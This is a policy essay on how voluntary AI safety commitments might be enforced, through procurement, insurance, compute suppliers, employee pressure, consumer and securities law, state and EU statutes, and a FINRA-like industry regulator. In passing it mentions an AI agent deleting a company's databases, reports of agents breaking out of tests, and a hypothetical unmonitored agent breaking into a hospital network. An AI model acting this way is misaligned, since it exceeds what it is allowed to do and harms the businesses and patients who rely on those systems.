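A large customer can stop buying, but it then has to replace a tool its staff may rely on. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) argues that this kind of pressure will enforce the Accord, because a company that releases unsafe AI risks losing customers and investors and being sued. This is plausible for faults customers can see, but they can't see an unmonitored session inside the developer.

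The US government is better placed than most customers to press AI developers because it buys from several rivals at once. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, added all three companies' products to its main purchasing schedule in August 2025. A single GSA contract clause can therefore apply to all three.

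GSA issued such a clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describe its terms, which deal much more with the government's use of a model than with the developer's.

| Stage | What the clause requires |
|---|---|
| Training | "Reasonable efforts" to design and train the model to answer factual questions accurately; no training on government data without authorisation |
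| Testing | The government may run automated assessments, including for safety |
| The contractor's own internal use | Generally nothing |
| Use by the government | Means of human oversight, a summary of an agent's recorded steps, and a government right to suspend use at any time |
| Changes and incidents | Notice within seven days if safeguards become materially weaker; notice within 72 hours of a security incident that may affect government data |

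The training requirement covers accuracy and objectivity, but not whether a model in training can reach the open internet or what the developer must do if it does. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only when the government is specifically buying a system with a language model as a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The panel's finding about unmonitored staff would fall outside the clause. An attack like the one on Hugging Face probably would too, unless it affected government data in a model the government was using.

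The clause is also hard to apply to a developer that sells through another company. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors may be held responsible for models they do not control. A small software firm could have to notify the government of weaker safeguards in another company's model, and would have to rely on that company to report them.

The government's first draft, in March, would have reduced developers' control over safety. It prohibited a model from refusing a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026). By June GSA had dropped a broad licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes. It made further changes after more than 75 comments over the summer, so even a very large buyer had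 to negotiate with its suppliers.

#### When the Pentagon stopped buying

In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk. It began removing Anthropic's Claude models from its systems and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

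Losing one of the world's largest customers did not make Anthropic change its policy. It could still sell to businesses and, under this ruling, to other federal agencies. A developer that was ignoring a safety panel might also keep doing so after losing a large customer.

The legal dispute also matters to a department that wants to drop a supplier for carelessness. In the summer, a California judge had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The appeals court, which was considering a different rule, held that what counted was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A department acting on a panel's report would be safer if it relied on the developer's conduct and could show that it was not punishing the company for its opinions.

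### Could insurers insist on repairs?

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer, charge it more, or make cover conditional on repairs. This worked in the nuclear industry, where a company that left the industry's inspection body risked losing its insurance. However, insurers are still deciding whether to cover AI developers.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) finds that cyber insurers, by contrast, now often cover AI explicitly. But the limits can be low, so a $5 million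 policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for break-ins by outsiders, so they may not pay when a customer's own AI agent does the damage with a valid password, as one did in April when it deleted a software company's databases in nine seconds.

Insurers are most worried that a fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims from its business customers on the same day, and they have no good way to price that risk. By contrast, *The coverage gap* cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company.

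Frontier developers have ordinary liability and cyber insurance, but their potential liabilities may be far larger than insurers will cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article from October published in Hindustan Times, reports that specialist insurers estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re offers cover for AI errors of up to $50 million. The head of one AI insurer said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

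Premiums for policies this small are unlikely to change a developer's behaviour. Suppose an insurer charges 5 per cent of the maximum payout each year, an invented rate. Doubling the premium on a $50 million policy after a bad report would add $2.5 million a year, much less than the cost of delaying a model. If $5 billion of cover existed at the same rate, doubling the premium would add $250 million a year, which would probably be enough to make the developer's finance director take an interest in the panel's findings.

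Insurers could still be useful as examiners. They often test an AI system by simulation before covering it, and can make safeguards a condition of the policy. Directors may also care more about their own insurance than about the company's. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that if staff report a safety problem internally under the Accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use that report to deny cover to the directors. Directors would then have good reason to fix the problem, but they might also prefer that staff not report it. An insurer should therefore deny cover for leaving a reported problem unfixed, and never for the report itself.

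### Chip and cloud suppliers

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, which developers buy or rent from a few companies. A cloud company could stop the work within hours by cutting off a developer's access. A chipmaker's refusal to sell would take longer to have an effect, because chips already in the developer's data centres would keep running.

Amazon used this power in January 2021 against Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler for failing to remove calls for violence. Parler went offline and took about a month to return with another host.

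Cutting off a large AI developer would hurt a cloud supplier more than cutting off a small customer like Parler. By the end of 2024 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which also rents Amazon's computers. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company after a reorganisation in October 2025, and sells it cloud services. If either supplier cut off its partner, it would lose sales and damage its own investment. Google's position is even more awkward because it owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with chips and competes with it. If Google cut Anthropic off over safety, the decision would look very much like an attack on a rival.

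Google is harder to threaten because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. Nvidia sells chips to most of the others, and its chief executive has opposed new oversight. Cloud suppliers could instead add a narrower term to new contracts, allowing them to suspend a particular training run if an independent panel found that it endangered outsiders. They would be more likely to use this power than one that ended the whole relationship.

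### Staff and public opinion

Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, so employees can pressure a company by threatening to leave. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

Employees may also use their influence against oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many of them owned shares in the company. A panel that asked for a long delay would also be asking staff to accept a financial loss.

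In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained his fears about AI in a public post. The post set off a flood of warnings on social media, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Amodei's essay and the two companies' promises on embedded evaluators followed soon afterwards. Reports of AI agents breaking out of tests were also causing alarm at the time, so it is impossible to say how much Coxon's resignation contributed to it.

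Anthropic has kept its promise more fully than OpenAI. But the Accord that both companies signed later that month contained nothing about slowing down, as the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out. Public pressure seems better at getting companies to make promises than at getting them to keep every part, because journalists and readers move on to other stories. A panel could help by regularly reporting how many days each recommendation has gone unanswered.

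For an employee, speaking out may mean losing a job, and shares that they have not yet earned.

### Which pressure is strongest, and which is likely?

In the table, 1 marks the strongest means and the one that people are most likely to use if a developer ignores a panel.

| Means | Who acts | What it costs them | Strength | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips or cloud computing | Suppliers | Sales, and the value of their shares in the developer | 1 | 6 |
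| Claiming a bond or agreed damages | The panel or another party to the contract | Legal costs; each developer must also put its own money at risk | 2 | 5 |
| Resignations and public protest | Employees and the public | Jobs and shares, for the employees | 3 | 1 |
| Ending purchases | Governments and large companies | A useful tool, and the cost of replacing it | 4 | 3 |
| Refusing cover or raising premiums | Insurers | Premiums | 5 | 2 |
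| Expulsion or loss of a certificate | The oversight body | Fees, and possibly a lawsuit | 6 | 4 |

A bond ranks second in strength only if the developers have already signed the contract and deposited enough money. Employees rank above large buyers because Google's staff changed the company's policy, while the Pentagon did not change Anthropic's. Insurers rank high for likelihood because they are already refusing to cover some AI risks for their own reasons.

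The weaker forms of pressure would be stronger if combined. If a government bought only from developers that belonged to an oversight body, and insurers also asked for membership, an expelled developer would lose both government sales and insurance cover. GSA could start by requiring its AI suppliers to fix serious problems found by a panel within a set time. It plans to turn its September clause into a formal regulation and must first invite public comments, so anyone who wants such a requirement could propose it then.

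## When does the law stand behind a voluntary promise?

A safety panel that can't punish a developer may still produce evidence for an agency or court that can. Suppose again that the panel finds staff using a new model without full monitoring. If the developer had told customers that it monitors everything, a consumer agency could treat the claim as deception. If an unmonitored agent then broke into a hospital's computers, a court could treat the lack of monitoring as negligence. Legislators could also require monitoring whether or not the developer had promised it, or give a private body the legal power to enforce it.

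### When a broken promise becomes a false statement

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which can include a company's false claims about its own safety. The FTC has to show that the company said or left out something likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that the statement or omission was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a customer was harmed.

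A claim to monitor every internal session is specific, and an examiner can check it against the logs. If a panel found that a third of sessions were unmonitored, the FTC could probably show that the claim was false but might have more trouble showing that it was material. Someone with a monthly subscription may not care how the developer's staff use an unreleased model, although a hospital choosing between two suppliers might.

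Looser promises are harder to enforce. A promise about the future is generally deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after abandoning it. Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause, so customers would have little basis for claiming that it hid the change. The White House Accord's signatories mostly stated beliefs, which are difficult to prove false.

The FTC has enforced a voluntary scheme before. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could join the Safe Harbor programme by publicly promising to follow European privacy principles. The FTC brought dozens of cases under it, mostly against companies that claimed to be members after their membership had lapsed. A false claim to belong to SAFA would be just as easy to prove. Establishing whether a member had tested its model properly would take much longer.

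The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, the company agrees to an order, often lasting 20 years, and pays a penalty if it breaks that order. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The order also required an outside assessment every two years, but even an assessment required by a federal order can miss the main problem. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective from early 2015 to early 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

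#### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an investigation into unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the agency sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers past safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also reportedly plans to question senior executives under oath.

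The FTC can use those documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. A voluntary panel would need the companies' permission to do the same. The FTC can also act against an "unfair" practice without finding a false promise, if the practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

The investigation may still have little effect. By early December, the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it. But he has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to real hacks.

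#### What a share listing would add

Investors may care more than customers about unmonitored models, because an accident could cost investors money. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public within a year.

An investor who sues for fraud normally has to prove that the company made a misleading statement about something important, and that it knew the truth or recklessly ignored it. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Companies face stricter rules for the registration statement they file before listing. People who bought the shares can sue over a serious error in it without proving that the company knew. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have good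 reason to ask about monitoring before they sign.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own cases. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million over statements it made about the safety of its 737 MAX after two of the planes crashed. The SEC alleged that Boeing had assured the public the aircraft was safe when it knew that a flight-control system posed a continuing problem. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the allegation.

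AI developers would find it harder than an aircraft maker to keep such statements accurate. Anderson (2026) observes in *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets* that a system may work differently six months after a company evaluated it, because the underlying model has changed. A developer's description of its monitoring could also become inaccurate in that time.

All these rules punish false statements, so a developer can comply by admitting a danger without reducing it. It could tell investors that it doesn't monitor all internal use and that this might cause serious harm. It could also promise less, because a company that publishes a detailed safety policy gives lawyers more to examine than one that publishes almost nothing. Laws against deception therefore work best alongside a law that requires disclosure.

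### When an industry standard becomes evidence

Someone harmed by an AI agent can sue its developer for negligence without relying on any promise. The victim must show that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused the harm. A court deciding what reasonable care meant will often look at what other companies in the industry do.

A standard written by SAFA could therefore affect companies that never joined. Suppose it required monitoring of all internal sessions, and four developers complied but a fifth did not. If an unmonitored agent from the fifth broke into a hospital's network and shut down its equipment, injured patients could use the standard as evidence that monitoring was practical and that rivals thought it necessary. The fifth developer would need a better defense than never having joined.

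Developers may also be tempted to write an easy standard and use it as a defence. American courts can reject that defence under a well-known precedent. In March 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather reports that had sent other tugs to shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable in 1932. It reasoned that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and that courts must decide what is reasonable.

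A negligence suit is possible only after someone has been harmed, and American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. A company that spent a month checking its computers after an AI break-in might recover nothing if no one was injured and no property was damaged. Victims would also need the developer's logs to prove what went wrong.

#### California's SB 813

California first considered giving developers more protection in exchange for outside certification. An early draft of Senate Bill 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private organisations chosen by the Attorney General certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This limited safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions,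 would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also let a lenient certifier sell protection from lawsuits.

Legislators dropped the presumption. A later draft would have set up a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards, according to the California State Assembly, and they dropped that too. The text that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is more modest:

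- By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognising expert AI auditors as "independent verification organizations", and procedures for suspending or removing them.
- The agency must convene working groups on standards that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.
- Auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result.
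- Each recognised auditor must report to the state every year on its methods and on any changes in funding or governance that bear on its independence.
- No developer has to hire one of these auditors.

The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The ban on payment by result is sensible, but a developer will still choose its own auditor and can choose another next time, much as the factories in Gujarat did.

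In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could present the audit as evidence of care, while a victim could use it to show that the developer ignored a fault the auditor had found. This part of the law will have little effect until the agency has identified some standards.

### Duties that apply without a promise

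A voluntary standard can gain legal force more directly under California's earlier law, SB 53. Large developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they approach incorporating industry-consensus best practices. These frameworks are binding, so Google would have a legal duty to follow a SAFA testing standard if it wrote in its framework that it did, but it could avoid that duty by leaving the standard out.

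Singer and colleagues note that California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits, which SB 53 does not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models sold there, wherever their developers are based. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Under the code, developers should bring in independent evaluators in most cases and report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days.

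A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it is meeting its legal duties, while one that refuses, as Meta did, must show this another way. SAFA's standards would be much stronger with a similar law behind them, because a developer that rejected the standards would still have to answer to a regulator.

#### How large are the penalties?

Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of $40 billion. The table shows the most it could pay in some simple cases.

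| Law | Maximum penalty | For this developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | $1.2 billion |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $4 million for two violations |
| Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million for one violation lasting a year |

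California would have to prove 1,200 violations to reach the European maximum fine of $1.2 billion. Even that might not be enough by itself. If fixing the monitoring would cost a developer $800 million in delayed sales and it sees a 50 per cent chance of a maximum fine, the expected fine is $600 million, which is less than the cost of the fix. A regulator therefore also needs the power to order the fix. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

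There has been little enforcement so far. The Commission gained its powers to fine these developers only in August 2026, and no fine is publicly known. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older, general laws, not on SB 53.

#### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a national law, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The bill would make developers of the largest models publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent verification organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

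The two legislators' June draft of a broader bill shows how strong such reviews could be. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to records, staff and systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have overseen the audits, with $300 million over three years. Such audits would address many of the objections to the Accord, although developers would still hire the auditors.

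The main dispute is about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

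Obernolte had hoped for a vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but a Republican president will still be able to veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory safety rules but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

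### Why stockbrokers can't leave FINRA

Congress could instead leave most of the daily work to an industry body and have a federal agency supervise it, as it did for stockbrokers. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, which says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people.

A broker has to give FINRA's investigators the records and testimony they ask for. If they find a breach, they can bring a case before a FINRA hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. It can't escape a penalty by resigning, because leaving FINRA, like being expelled, usually ends its business as a broker.

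SAFA, as its planners have described it, would have almost none of this.

| | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers that serve the public | Voluntary |
| Rules | The SEC reviews them and can change them | No government review |
| Access | Members must provide records and testimony | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
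| Outside appeal | The SEC, then the courts | None announced |

Regulators do not always use the legal powers they have. FINRA gained the power to place special restrictions on high-risk brokers, but did not apply them to any firm in the first year. Fortune (2026) reports that a consulting firm that advises lawyers in securities cases had found at least 13 brokers it thought qualified for the restrictions.

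#### The Treasury-backed plan

In July the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. It left open how to fund the new body, which tests it would run and what the SEC would do, according to Bloomberg's account in Claims Journal. The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator but has no obvious expertise in judging whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon. The executive order for a public-private body later stalled, and the companies turned to SAFA.

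They had a practical reason to want federal rules. In June the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable them worldwide overnight. TechCentral reports that Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after talks that the company said had no rules or protocol to follow. A FINRA for AI might make such decisions more predictable, but the government could still use export controls again.

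#### Can a private body use public power?

American courts limit how much government power Congress may hand to private organisations. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. In 2022, another appeals court struck down the rule-making powers of a private authority that Congress had created in 2020 to regulate horse racing, because the FTC had too little control over the authority's rules. Congress then let the FTC change the rules, but appeals courts have since disagreed about the authority's enforcement powers.

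The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that closer government supervision makes a private AI regulator safer from legal challenge but may slow it down. An early SEC chairman said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door" while the stock exchanges governed themselves. After self-regulation left gaps, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975.

The institute proposes several specialised private bodies, each under an agency that knows the field. One could test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, for example, and another for biological risks under the health department. These bodies could update their tests quickly, while a public agency would make or promptly review any decision to block a model or punish its developer. This division of powers is sensible, but someone would still have to look for problems that affect the whole company,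 such as staff using an unreleased model without monitoring, because several small bodies could easily miss them.

### Does self-regulation prepare the way for law or replace it?

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that industry bodies can be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research group, he worries about rules that benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Elizabeth Wilkins, who heads the institute, objects more strongly in *Fear Itself* (2026) and wants democratic oversight in which workers and civil society take part.

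Supporters of self-regulation emphasise speed and expertise. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) points out that AI changes much faster than federal agencies normally write rules. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) argues that INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, worked because the industry supplied people who knew what to look for, and that inspection by people who don't can be worse than nothing. But its writer, who sits on INPO's advisory board, also thinks companies regulate themselves partly because they expect the government to step in otherwise, and he doubts that Washington can still make that threat credible.

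Some supporters openly want self-regulation to keep the government away. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that an effective industry scheme reduces the threat of outside regulation. If the scheme works, this may be a fair exchange. But governments may relax before anyone knows whether it works, as happened with audit firms before Enron and with coal ash before the Tennessee spill.

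Voluntary work can also make a law easier to write. Developers were already publishing safety frameworks when California required large developers to do so. The companies had shown that publishing them was practical, and legislators could see what the frameworks left out. INPO worked alongside the nuclear regulator and did not replace it.

AI oversight in the United States looks more like auditing before Enron, because no federal regulator stands behind the industry's scheme. Under Hassabis's proposal, reviews would become compulsory once the tests had proved effective. Congress could reduce the risk of endless delay by setting the date for compulsory reviews in advance and letting a public agency, not the developers, judge whether the tests were ready.

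### What happens at the border?

Hassabis would apply his rules to every frontier model offered in the United States, including Chinese ones. The government could keep an untested model off the American market, but it would have trouble making a company in China open its training records. Some Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and no regulator can recall every copy once people have downloaded them.

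Other countries may not accept an American body's decisions. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expect allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to be reluctant to treat an American body funded by AI companies as the authority on international standards. TechCentral notes that African governments would have no seat on the board Hassabis proposes, although the board's decisions could determine which models their citizens can use.

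Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, said of voluntary compliance that "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." He believes the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, succeeded because countries and banks that ignored its standards faced real consequences.

The European Union can impose such costs on foreign developers because they want to sell there. A developer could respond by keeping its newest model out of Europe. It is less clear how far the AI Act reaches a model that only a developer's staff in California use.
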